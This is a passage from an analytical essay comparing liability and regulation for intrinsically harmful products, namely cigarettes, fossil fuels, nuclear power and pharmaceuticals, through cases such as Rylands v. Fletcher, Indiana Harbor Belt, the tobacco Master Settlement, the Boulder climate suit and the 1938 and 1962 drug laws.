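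Reynolds warned that such verdicts could amount to a ban on cigarettes. McDonald considered this too speculative, and the trial judge had already told the jury that cigarettes are not defective merely because tobacco naturally contains nicotine and carcinogens. The plaintiff claimed that Reynolds had made Salems more harmful than necessary.

Izzarelli's cancer was intrinsic harm under the perfect-use test, because she smoked the cigarettes as Reynolds intended. Yet some of the danger came from design choices the company could have made differently. A harm can therefore be intrinsic to a product as sold without being necessary to that kind of product, and design-defect law can apply to the unnecessary part.

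How much of a cigarette's danger is unnecessary depends on what counts as a cigarette. In a 2013 Massachusetts case, a deceased smoker's son sued on behalf of her estate and proposed an alternative design with relatively safe levels of carcinogens and too little nicotine to be addictive. The court refused to assume that a cigarette must be addictive and carry a high risk of cancer. A manufacturer might reply that few smokers would buy the alternative. If courts still accept the alternative as a reasonable design, nearly every cigarette on the market becomes defective. That is close to category liability, which treats a whole type of product as defective.

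Connecticut went further in *Bifolck v. Philip Morris*, a similar case about Marlboros. The state's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement's rule on designs, partly because the rule assumes that a product cannot be unsafe unless someone could make it safer. A victim in Connecticut can win without offering an alternative design by proving that the product's risks so clearly exceed its utility that a reasonable, informed consumer would not buy it. This rule extends beyond the nearly useless products covered by comment e, such as exploding cigars, but the more useful a product is, the more dangerous it must be before its seller is liable.

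Courts in Florida and Pennsylvania have also declined to adopt section 2(b). Twerski and Henderson argue that this disagreement is mostly about wording, since in the great majority of states a design claim reaches the jury only if the victim offers a plausible alternative design. The Connecticut Supreme Court was not persuaded by such counts of states, and quoted the Pennsylvania judges' warning that published appeals are a small and unusual sample of cases, and that evidence that helped win some of them need not be required in every case.

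### Activities that stay dangerous despite care

The law on dangerous activities developed from an accident in Lancashire in 1860, when water from John Rylands's new reservoir broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands had hired contractors to build the reservoir and did not know about the shafts. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords still held him liable, because he had brought the water onto his land for a "non-natural" use.

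At least two major dam failures in the preceding years had made reservoirs a public concern, according to Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*. Judges and scholars have argued ever since about whether "non-natural" means any change from a state of nature, an uncommon use of land, or a use unsuitable for the place. Most American courts now look for uses that are both unusual and distinctively dangerous.

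Section 519 of the Second Restatement turned this into a general rule. A person who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the resulting harm even if they took "the utmost care". The liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, so a quarry is strictly liable for injuries from flying rock but not for those of a visitor who trips over a box of dynamite. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify.

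The table applies them to two cases that Judge Richard Posner compared in 1990, in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the crops. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago.

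| Factor in section 520 | Balloon over New York | Chemical in a tank car |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes, balloonists could not choose where to land | Very low if the tank car is well maintained |
| Harm likely to be great | Possibly, if he had hit the crowd | Possibly, if the whole load had escaped |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Yes | No, care would normally prevent a leak |
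| Activity is uncommon | Yes | Railways carry many chemicals that are at least as hazardous |
| Unsuitable place | Yes, a crowded city | Hard to avoid, because the main rail hubs are in cities |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Yes, it was recreation | Nobody proposed a practical substitute |

Posner first asks whether care can remove the risk. If it can, negligence law already gives people a reason to be careful. If it cannot, the only ways to prevent accidents are to move the activity, do less of it or replace it with something else, and negligence law gives a careful operator no reason to consider any of these.

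Suppose a contractor can demolish a building with explosives for $50,000 or with a wrecking ball for $60,000. Even careful blasting would cause an expected $15,000 of damage to nearby houses, while the wrecking ball would cause almost none. Under negligence, a careful contractor owes the neighbours nothing and chooses the explosives. Under strict liability, the contractor also pays for the damage, which raises the expected cost of blasting to $65,000, so it chooses the wrecking ball.

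Section 20 of the Third Restatement reduces the six factors to two conditions: the activity must be highly risky even with reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Driving is the standard example of an activity excluded because it is common. One defence of this exclusion is that drivers expose one another to similar risks and share in the benefits. Shavell (2024) calls the requirement that an activity be uncommon "a serious mistake of policy". He finds that courts interpret "common" so broadly that few activities clearly count as uncommon, and argues that strict liability for common dangerous activities would reduce accidents. Common activities also have more participants, so they can do more harm in total.

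The law on farm animals shows how far commonness and usefulness can shield the owner of a known danger from strict liability. In 2012 a ram in Washington State knocked down an 82-year-old man and kept butting him, and he spent sixteen days in hospital. He asked the court to make owners strictly liable for rams, arguing that everyone knows they are more dangerous than ewes. The court refused, relying on the Second Restatement, under which the temper of stud animals is "so inseparable from their usefulness for breeding purposes" that their owners should not face strict liability. Comment k rests on essentially the same reasoning.

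So the rules for products and activities treat common use similarly. Section 20 excludes activities in common usage, and comment d protects products that people widely use. In both cases, judges are reluctant to impose strict liability for a danger that much of the public has accepted. Neither the owner of a reservoir in 1860 nor the maker of an exploding cigar could rely on that acceptance.

### A leaking tank car

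The chemical in *Indiana Harbor Belt* was acrylonitrile, which manufacturers use in fibres, plastics and dyes. American Cyanamid had loaded 20,000 gallons of it into a leased tank car. In January 1979, workers at a railway yard just south of Chicago noticed liquid pouring from the car's outlet, which had a broken lid. The authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours, and the railway spent $981,022.75 on the cleanup. The railway sued Cyanamid for the money and won in the trial court under strict liability.

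Posner's appeals court overturned the award. Acrylonitrile does not corrode a well-kept tank car, so the leak was probably caused by carelessness, which a negligence claim could address. Strict liability would also have been hard to confine to acrylonitrile, which ranked fifty-third for hazard among the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes. The railway's lawyer conceded that her argument would cover at least the fifty-two ranked above it.

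The railway had emphasised how poisonous and flammable the chemical was. Posner replied that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities". Natural gas is also poisonous and flammable, yet running a gas well is not an abnormally dangerous activity. Posner's distinction resembles the one between hazard and risk. According to vLex's *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016), a federal court in Nebraska applied the same reasoning in 2005 when it held that being listed as hazardous under federal law was not enough to bring hydrogen sulfide under the rule.

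The decision also protects manufacturers. A company does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity just because its product becomes dangerous after leaving its premises, even if it could foresee the danger. Posner doubted that a chemical company would become expert enough in railways to choose safer routes. But he said that if Cyanamid could have switched to a less hazardous chemical, there would have been an argument for making manufacturers strictly liable for accidents during shipment. Asking whether a safer chemical was available is similar to asking whether a product had a reasonable alternative design.

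Under Posner's approach, strict liability would rarely apply. After most accidents, someone can identify an inspection that a worker should have made, and a court can conclude that care would have prevented the accident. The approach is less convincing where many people handle the same dangerous thing and some of them will predictably make mistakes. Perfect care by everyone might prevent every leak, but a shipper that sends thousands of tank cars through cities can expect some to leak.

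### Explosives in a shop and in a blast

Dynamite can fall under the rules for defective products or those for abnormally dangerous activities, depending on what has gone wrong. For example, a shop might sell dynamite with no defects and proper warnings to a licensed contractor, who blasts carefully but still wrecks a neighbour's garage.

The neighbour will probably lose a claim against the shop. The dynamite exploded as its buyer expected, so it was not unreasonably dangerous under comment i. Under section 2(b), the neighbour would have to describe a safer explosive that still breaks rock at a reasonable cost. Comment d weighs against arguing that nobody should sell dynamite, and dynamite is too useful to be a manifestly unreasonable product under comment e. Section 519 does not help the neighbour either, because the dangerous activity was the blasting, which the shop did not carry out.

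A claim against the contractor should succeed. The leading New York case, *Spano v. Perini* (1969), had very similar facts. Contractors building a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage. The trial court awarded the garage's owner about $4,400 and the owner of a car inside it $329, though neither had tried to prove carelessness. New York's highest court adopted strict liability and abandoned its 1893 rule, which had required proof of negligence unless the blast threw debris onto the neighbour's property. The 1893 court had worried about obstructing the growth of towns. The 1969 court answered that nobody was trying to stop the blasting, and that the issue was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage". It sent the case back only to determine whether the blast had caused the damage.

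The shop can still be strictly liable in other cases. If a detonator goes off early and injures a worker because it was badly made, it has a manufacturing defect under section 402A. If the shop's own stock explodes and damages nearby houses, the dangerous activity is storing the explosives. According to a ruling on Justia, a legal database, the first Restatement (1938) treated storing explosives as ultrahazardous because no precautions could make it reasonably certain that the explosives would not go off.

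The difference between the shop and the contractor is partly one of control. The contractor decides where to blast, how large a charge to use and whether to use a wrecking ball instead. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* quotes the Third Restatement's explanation that blasting causes harm essentially on its own, to a neighbour who usually did nothing except own property nearby. A smoker chose to buy the cigarettes and lit each one. But this does not explain why a cigarette maker should be protected from a claim by a passive smoker, who is as uninvolved as the owner of the garage.

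Protecting a shop that sells dynamite from liability does little harm as long as the contractor who uses it can pay for the damage. A contractor who has to compensate the neighbours will buy less dynamite, so the cost of the damage still affects the shop's sales. This argument fails when the person who uses the product is a criminal with no money, as in many shootings. The victims then have nobody to sue except the seller, and since 2005 a federal law has blocked most such suits against gun companies. An AI developer might resemble the shop or the contractor, depending on who runs the system.

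### Nuclear accidents and the limits of liability

Even a large company may be unable to pay for the worst accident it could cause. In the 1950s, American power companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Private insurance covered $60 million of that, and the federal government promised the rest.

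Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool funded by the industry. The operator of each large nuclear plant now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that limit, although Congress has committed to considering further compensation.

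In return for the cap, operators give up some of their defences. If federal regulators declare a release of radiation serious enough, the operator cannot avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care. Regulators did not make that declaration after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but insurers still paid about $70 million in claims and legal costs.

The pool gives each company a financial interest in the safety of its competitors' reactors, which ordinary liability does not. The cap gives operators less reason to prevent the most severe accidents, because they do not have to pay for damage above it. It amounts to a subsidy whose value is uncertain, because nobody can measure well how likely such an accident is. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times what the American fund contains. After an accident on that scale in the United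 States, most of the victims' compensation would depend on a vote in Congress.

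## Tobacco and fossil fuels: harm from ordinary use

Cigarettes and fossil fuels, the two standard examples of intrinsic harm, were already part of daily life when scientists worked out how dangerous they were. Governments therefore had to regulate established industries with millions of customers, whereas Congress set the terms for nuclear power before most reactors existed. Both the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also spent years disputing findings that their own researchers accepted, which makes it hard to tell whether governments were responding to the product or to the behaviour of the companies selling it.

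### The evidence and the first warning label

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 hospital patients who had lung cancer with 709 similar patients who did not. Each group included 649 men. Of these, 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the men without it. Sick people may misremember their habits, so Doll and Hill then asked tens of thousands of healthy British doctors how much they smoked and tracked their deaths. The American Cancer Society did the same with almost 188,000 men. Within a few years both studies found far more lung cancer deaths among the smokers. In 1953 a team led by Ernst Wynder produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin.

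Cigarette makers disputed the findings, beginning with a joint newspaper advertisement in January 1954. Ten years later the Surgeon General, the American government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, then planned to require a warning of death from cancer on cigarette packets and in advertisements.

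Congress replaced that plan with a weaker one. From January 1966, each packet had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The same law prohibited any other compulsory health warning on packets, and for several years it stopped the FTC from requiring one in advertisements. Strict regulation did not come soon after the government accepted the evidence of harm in 1964, which suggests that intrinsic harm alone is not enough to bring it about.

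### Why smokers lost in court

Smokers began suing in 1954. *New Theories of Cigarette Liability* (Grant, 1994) describes two waves of cases, one in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. Plaintiffs won no cases in the first wave. They dropped more than a hundred cases, partly because the companies refused every compromise and could outspend them.

The few cases litigated to the end failed mainly because courts thought the danger had not been foreseeable. A Florida jury found that Lucky Strikes had given Edwin Green lung cancer, but also that the manufacturer could not have known they would. His case ended in 1969, after twelve years, when a federal appeals court held that comment i protected ordinary cigarettes. By then strict liability had made foreseeability less important. By the 1980s the companies were arguing that the danger was too obvious to need a warning. Grant notes the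 irony that they had earlier escaped liability because courts thought the danger was unforeseeable.

That protection was deliberate. *Cigarette Law* (Givelber, 1998) quotes William Prosser, who drafted the rule, telling colleagues that they had added "defective" because "unreasonably dangerous" alone might expose sellers of whiskey and cigarettes to liability. Givelber concludes that the law adapted to cigarettes more than their makers adapted to it.

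Warning labels also helped protect tobacco companies from lawsuits. In 1969 Congress barred states from imposing their own health-based requirements on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, sued over inadequate warnings, and her family continued the case after she died of lung cancer. In 1992 the Supreme Court held in that case that a jury verdict can amount to a state requirement, so the 1969 law blocked most claims that later advertisements should have warned smokers more clearly. Smokers could still claim that a company had lied or conspired to hide the facts, so they had a better chance of winning if they sued over the companies' conduct than over their warnings.

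Grant instead proposed treating high-tar cigarettes as defective because the same companies already sold low-tar ones. Later research undermined this proposal. Smokers of low-tar brands inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and in 2001 the National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the design change had reduced disease. A design that looks safer in machine tests may not remove the harm when people use the product.

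### The states' lawsuits and the Master Settlement

In 1994 a paralegal leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, then one of the largest American cigarette makers. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that Brown & Williamson was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress in April 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

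Mississippi sued the industry a few weeks later, and other states followed. They wanted repayment of what they had spent on treating sick smokers, mostly through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. When individual smokers sued, the companies' best argument was that the smokers had chosen to smoke, but the companies could not use this argument against the states. The states could also use statistics for the whole population instead of proving what had caused any one person's cancer.

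Few states argued that the cigarette itself was defective. Of the forty complaints Givelber counts, eleven explicitly relied on product liability. Fourteen alleged negligence instead, in some cases over conduct such as marketing to children, and four avoided injury law altogether. Across the complaints, states accused the companies of consumer fraud, conspiracy and breaking competition law by agreeing not to develop safer cigarettes. Some also argued that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves by leaving taxpayers with the medical bills.

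Yet Givelber thinks all these theories rest on the same idea, that the makers of an inherently dangerous product should pay for the injuries it causes. On this reading, the states alleged misconduct but were seeking something close to product category liability. Legal scholars' attitudes were changing too, and in 1997 the American Law Institute voted to remove tobacco from its list of common products that plaintiffs could not challenge without proposing a safer design.

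The industry settled first with Mississippi for $3.7 billion, Florida for $11.3 billion and Texas for $15.3 billion, according to Givelber. Minnesota settled for about $6 billion in May 1998, after a trial that made millions of pages of company documents public. In November 1998 the other forty-six states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers, who agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over the first twenty-five years and to make further payments for as long as they sell cigarettes. The companies also stopped using billboards and cartoon characters, closed their joint lobbying and research bodies, and paid for a foundation that campaigns against youth smoking. In return, the states dropped their claims, but individual smokers kept the right to sue.

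The $206 billion is spread over twenty-five years, which makes it about $8.2 billion a year, or only roughly 35 cents for each packet Americans bought in 1998. The companies covered this by raising prices, so smokers paid most of it. The payments also fall when people buy fewer cigarettes, which gives states a financial interest in continued smoking. The settlement worked much like a tax, and the companies stayed in business.

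The federal government brought its own case under a law written to fight organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and low-tar cigarettes. The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court held that the law allowed only remedies that prevent future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, which began appearing in newspapers and on television in 2017.

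### A product too dangerous for the drug law

While the states were suing, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes under the law on medicines and medical devices. That law defines a drug partly as something intended to affect the structure or function of the body. In 1996 the agency concluded that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it. It then restricted advertising and sales to minors, but left cigarettes on the market for adults.

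Brown & Williamson and other companies challenged the rules, and the Supreme Court struck them down by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's argument for the majority had five main steps:

1. The law requires the FDA to make sure that the drugs and devices it regulates are safe and effective for their intended use.
2. The FDA had itself found that cigarettes were unsafe and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year.
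3. If the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would therefore have to ban them.
4. Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, and all of them assumed that adults would still be able to buy it.
5. Congress therefore could not have meant the drug law to cover cigarettes.

The third step is the most disputed. The FDA argued that leaving cigarettes on sale was safer for public health than a sudden ban, because a ban would force tens of millions of addicted people to go through withdrawal or buy from a black market. O'Connor replied that the law requires the agency to judge whether a product's benefits to its users outweigh its risks, and does not let the agency keep a dangerous product on sale because removing it would cause other problems. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the law's wording plainly covers nicotine and that the agency can choose remedies short of a ban.

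As a result, nicotine patches had to pass FDA review but cigarettes did not. A requirement to prove safety works for products that can meet it or that legislators are willing to ban. Cigarettes could not meet it, and Congress was not willing to ban them.

### The public-health standard and generational bans

Congress wrote a different test in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Before authorising a new tobacco product through the main route, the FDA must find that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency considers the effect on the whole population, including the chances that smokers will quit and that people who have never used tobacco will start.

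Suppose, with invented figures, that a nicotine pouch gets 100,000 smokers to give up cigarettes and adds five years to each of their lives. It also attracts 200,000 people who would otherwise have used no nicotine, and each of them loses three months of life. The pouch adds 500,000 years of life and takes away 50,000, so it should be authorised even though it is not safe. If it attracted teenagers and hardly any smokers switched, it should be rejected. In January 2025 the FDA used this standard to authorise twenty versions of Zyn, the best-selling pouch brand in the United States.

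The 2009 Act forbids the FDA from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. Cigarettes on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, and a new cigarette can be sold if it is similar enough to an old one. A company with a much less harmful product may therefore have to produce more evidence than one selling ordinary cigarettes.

**Generational bans** go further by making it illegal ever to sell tobacco to people born after a certain date. Brookline, Massachusetts, adopted one in 2020 for people born in this century. The state's highest court upheld it in 2024, and more than a dozen other Massachusetts towns have copied it. New Zealand passed a national version in 2022, but a new government repealed it in early 2024 before it affected any sales. The Maldives began enforcing a ban in November 2025 for everyone born in 2007 or later. British shops must apply a generational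 ban from January 2027.

Critics say these laws will enlarge the black market and will eventually allow cigarette sales to a 50-year-old but not to a 49-year-old. Supporters want to stop the next generation from becoming addicted, and answer that most smokers start young and later wish they had not. Neither side's argument depends on whether the tobacco companies lied.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

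Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, studied climate change from the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts matched later observations. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

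The company's leaders said something different in public. In 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than twenty years earlier. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that included Exxon, also campaigned against emissions limits by stressing scientific doubt, although its technical advisers had written in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied.

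ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew, and points out that its scientists published in journals and contributed to international climate reports. Supran and colleagues' results partly support this defence, because they also found that Exxon's forecasts were about the same as those of academic and government scientists at the time. Governments could have learned nearly everything important from their own researchers. Tobacco companies had more to hide, because much of the best evidence on how they controlled nicotine was in their own files. A claimant against oil companies must also show that people would have burned less fuel if the companies had been honest, which is harder than showing that the companies misled them.

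### Suing oil companies

American cities and states have sued oil companies dozens of times since 2017. Some complaints include a claim for defective design, but most rely on deception or **public nuisance**, an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as the right to safe roads or clean water. A design claim would usually fail for the same reasons that protected cigarette makers. Petrol works as its buyers expect, and no refinery can make a version that burns without producing carbon dioxide. Most victims also never bought the fuel that harmed them.

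A deception claim avoids the problem of separability because a company can sell petrol without misleading people about it, even if it cannot sell petrol without causing carbon dioxide emissions. Such a claim also answers the dynamite shop's defence that somebody else caused the explosion. Drivers and power stations burn most of the oil industry's products, so a claimant needs to show that the seller itself did something wrong.

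The power company RWE burns coal in its own power stations, so it is more like the contractor who sets off the dynamite. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked a German court to make RWE pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting his town from a swollen glacial lake, to match RWE's estimated share of industrial emissions. He did not need to prove deception. In May 2025 the court rejected his claim because the flood risk to his house was too low, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage in another country.

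The most important American case is *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 for nuisance and trespass. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Boulder wants compensation for wildfires it says climate change worsened, and that it accuses the companies of playing down risks their own research had shown. The companies say federal law bars such claims in state courts. The Supreme Court heard their appeal on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. A decision is likely by June 2027.

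Much of the argument concerned whether Boulder was really suing over deception or over pollution. Boulder's lawyer said the case was not about emissions. But his clients' injury came from a warmer climate, and deception could contribute to that only by leading people to burn more fuel. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly cited earlier decisions that treat pollution crossing state borders as a federal matter. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with tobacco and opioid lawsuits and asked whether federal law should have blocked those too. The companies' lawyer answered that those cases involved more specific harms and no air or water pollution.

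Most of the justices seemed to doubt Boulder's position at the hearing, according to Roll Call. But a law professor quoted in Drugmand (2026), *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, thought the companies' broadest argument, that the Constitution itself bars these suits, "had a bad day". The companies could still win on their narrower argument, that the Clean Air Act overrides state law. That argument became more awkward to make in 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency renounced its authority to regulate greenhouse gases under the Act. Justice Neil Gorsuch wondered whether this meant nobody could sue at all.

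The Court might also avoid the question. Several justices asked whether they could hear the case before the Colorado courts had finished with it. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so the other eight could split 4–4, which would leave in place the Colorado decision allowing the suit to continue.

### Climate superfund laws

Vermont and New York tried a more direct approach in 2024 with **climate superfund laws**, named after the federal programme that charges companies for cleaning up toxic waste sites. New York's law would have collected $75 billion over twenty-five years from companies whose fuels produced more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024, with each paying according to its share. The state did not have to prove that any company had lied or been careless, so the law came much closer to imposing liability for the product itself than the tobacco cases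 did.

Two federal judges struck the law down within a month. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the Clean Air Act and the federal government's control of foreign affairs do not allow the law, because it would in effect regulate emissions across state and national borders. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Sannes relied on a 2021 decision against New York City, in which an appeals court treated a demand for damages as a form of regulation. *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (Jones, 2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel reached the same conclusion in a separate case on 23 September and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law.

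Both rulings are about which government may charge the companies, and leave open whether the companies deserve to pay. Congress could pass a national version, though the current administration sides with the companies and is suing to stop Vermont's law. Brown (2026), in *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case*, expects the first ruling to make other states, including Connecticut, more hesitant.

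### The product or the conduct

Comparing cigarettes and fossil fuels with two other products helps to separate the effects of intrinsic harm from those of corporate deception.

| Product | Main source of harm | Evidence of deception | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Intrinsic | A federal court found it in 2006 | Large settlements, advertising limits, some generational bans |
| Fossil fuels | Intrinsic | Strong documents, but no American trial yet | Carbon prices and efficiency rules; lawsuits pending |
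| Prescription opioids | Mostly incidental | Guilty pleas by Purdue Pharma | Settlements worth over $50 billion; still on prescription |
| Alcohol | Partly intrinsic | No comparable court finding | Taxes, age limits and licensed sellers |

Opioid companies paid enormous sums even though most of the harm from their products is incidental, so misconduct can be enough to make an industry pay. Alcohol causes much disease in people who drink it as its makers intend, yet few governments are trying to phase it out. Four products are too few to prove a rule, especially since they also differ in popularity and usefulness. But the comparison fits the history of tobacco. Its danger was well known by 1964, but courts did little about it, and the companies paid heavily only after their documents became public.

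Deception explains less about how far the restrictions went. It mainly affected when companies had to pay and how much the public trusted them. The nature of the harm affected whether governments wanted to eliminate the product. Governments did not phase out opioids after their makers' misconduct, because patients still need them. Cigarettes face generational bans because smoking is unsafe even when companies are honest and manufacture carefully. Smoke-free laws depended even less on misconduct, since they spread after research in the 1980s showed that smoke harms people nearby.

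### Why governments price carbon and stigmatise cigarettes

The consent test implies that governments should treat fossil fuels more harshly than tobacco, because tobacco mostly kills its users, while climate change also affects people who have never owned a car. However, governments warn consumers more strongly about tobacco, with frightening photographs on cigarette packets but not on petrol pumps.

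Tobacco and fossil fuel regulation overlap in some ways. Tax often makes up more than half the retail price of cigarettes, while carbon taxes and trading schemes covered only a little over a quarter of global emissions in 2025. Trading schemes limit total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits within that limit. A few authorities have also borrowed from tobacco policy. The Hague, for example, banned fossil fuel advertisements in its public spaces from the start of 2025.

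The most important difference between tobacco and fossil fuels is the size of the benefit. Fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and a sudden ban would stop most lorries, cut off heating in many hospitals and halt much fertiliser production. A smoker who quits loses some pleasure and goes through withdrawal, but soon becomes healthier and saves money.

Prices give a rough measure of this difference. In 2023 the US government estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, though the present administration has abandoned that figure. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms, which would do roughly $1.70 of damage. Adding that to a price of $3.50 would make petrol about 50% more expensive, and most people would still buy some. In 1998, when a packet of cigarettes cost about $2, Givelber asked how many people would smoke at $25 or $40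 a packet. He argued that sales at the ordinary price do not show that cigarettes are worth their full cost, because buyers do not pay most of it. The same argument applies to petrol, but the gap between the price and the full cost is much smaller.

A price also suits carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. A tax encourages people to cut emissions first where that is cheapest, without officials having to decide which journeys or factories are worthwhile. Governments have been willing to ban a harmful part of a fuel when it can be removed. Lead in petrol damaged children's brains, but refiners had other ways to stop engines knocking, and by 2021 no country still sold leaded petrol for cars. Carbon can't be removed in the same way because it is what makes the fuel burn.

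Each country also gains more from acting alone on tobacco than on fossil fuels. If Britain reduces smoking, almost all the people who live longer are in Britain. If it reduces its carbon emissions, it pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each government is tempted to wait for the others.

Finally, stigma works best against a minority. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and roughly one in ten do now, and restrictions became easier to pass as fewer people smoked. Nearly every voter uses fossil fuels, often with no practical alternative. Climate campaigners have therefore usually targeted producers, which is another reason evidence of deception matters so much in their lawsuits.

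## Pharmaceuticals: approval before sale

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until it has convinced the FDA that the drug is safe and that it works, whereas the makers of cigarettes and petrol did not have to prove their products safe before selling them. Most other countries have a similar rule for drugs, and some proposals for licensing frontier AI copy it.

### A poisonous elixir

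Before 1938, selling a poisonous medicine in the United States was usually legal. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the case that changed this. Doctors were already treating streptococcal infections safely with tablets of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, although medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

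FDA inspectors could seize the elixir only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so the company had mislabelled it. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Inspectors and local officials retrieved all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. At the same death rate, the recovered gallons would have killed about 4,000 more people.

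The company's owner denied responsibility because "there was no error in the manufacture of the product". He was right that every bottle followed the recipe. Patients also took the medicine as directed, so the harm was intrinsic under the perfect-use test. The harm was easy to separate from the benefit, since the tablets worked without the solvent. A few animal tests would have exposed the danger. Testing before sale suits intrinsic harm because the danger is already in the product, but no test can reveal whether a later batch will be contaminated or a customer will be careless.

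Congress had been considering a new drug law for five years, and the deaths led it to pass one in 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company had to send the FDA an application with evidence that the drug was safe, but it did not have to show that the drug worked. The application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time, usually within sixty days.

### Thalidomide and proof of benefit

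In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in other countries were taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more, according to Global Health NOW. Each request restarted the sixty-day review period. Merrell withdrew its application after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 cases worldwide, including at least 17 babies born in the United States, where about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in an unregulated trial.

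Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove effectiveness through well-controlled studies, obtain consent from trial participants and report serious side effects after sale. The FDA also had to approve each drug before it could be sold, so a drug could no longer go on sale by default because a reviewer was slow.

A drug's safety is hard to judge separately from its effectiveness. Severe nausea is acceptable in a drug that cures cancer but not in one that does nothing, and a useless drug can also keep a patient from taking a better one. This helps explain why a safety disaster led to an effectiveness requirement, even though the existing law had kept thalidomide off the American market.

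### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new drug now normally goes through six stages:

1. Researchers test it in the laboratory and on animals to look for poisoning and choose a starting dose. The FDA can stop human trials from going ahead.
2. In phase 1, some 20 to 100 people take it, often healthy volunteers, so that researchers can study safety and dosage.
3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives early evidence of benefit.
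4. In phase 3, researchers usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment.
5. The FDA reviews the results, the factory and the proposed label.
6. After approval, the company reports side effects, and the FDA can require further studies or stronger warnings.

About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. The sixth stage is necessary because trials are too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a side effect affects 1 patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take the drug in trials. The chance that none of them has it is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 per cent. If 5 million people then take the drug, about 500 will have the side effect.

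### A product, a use and a label

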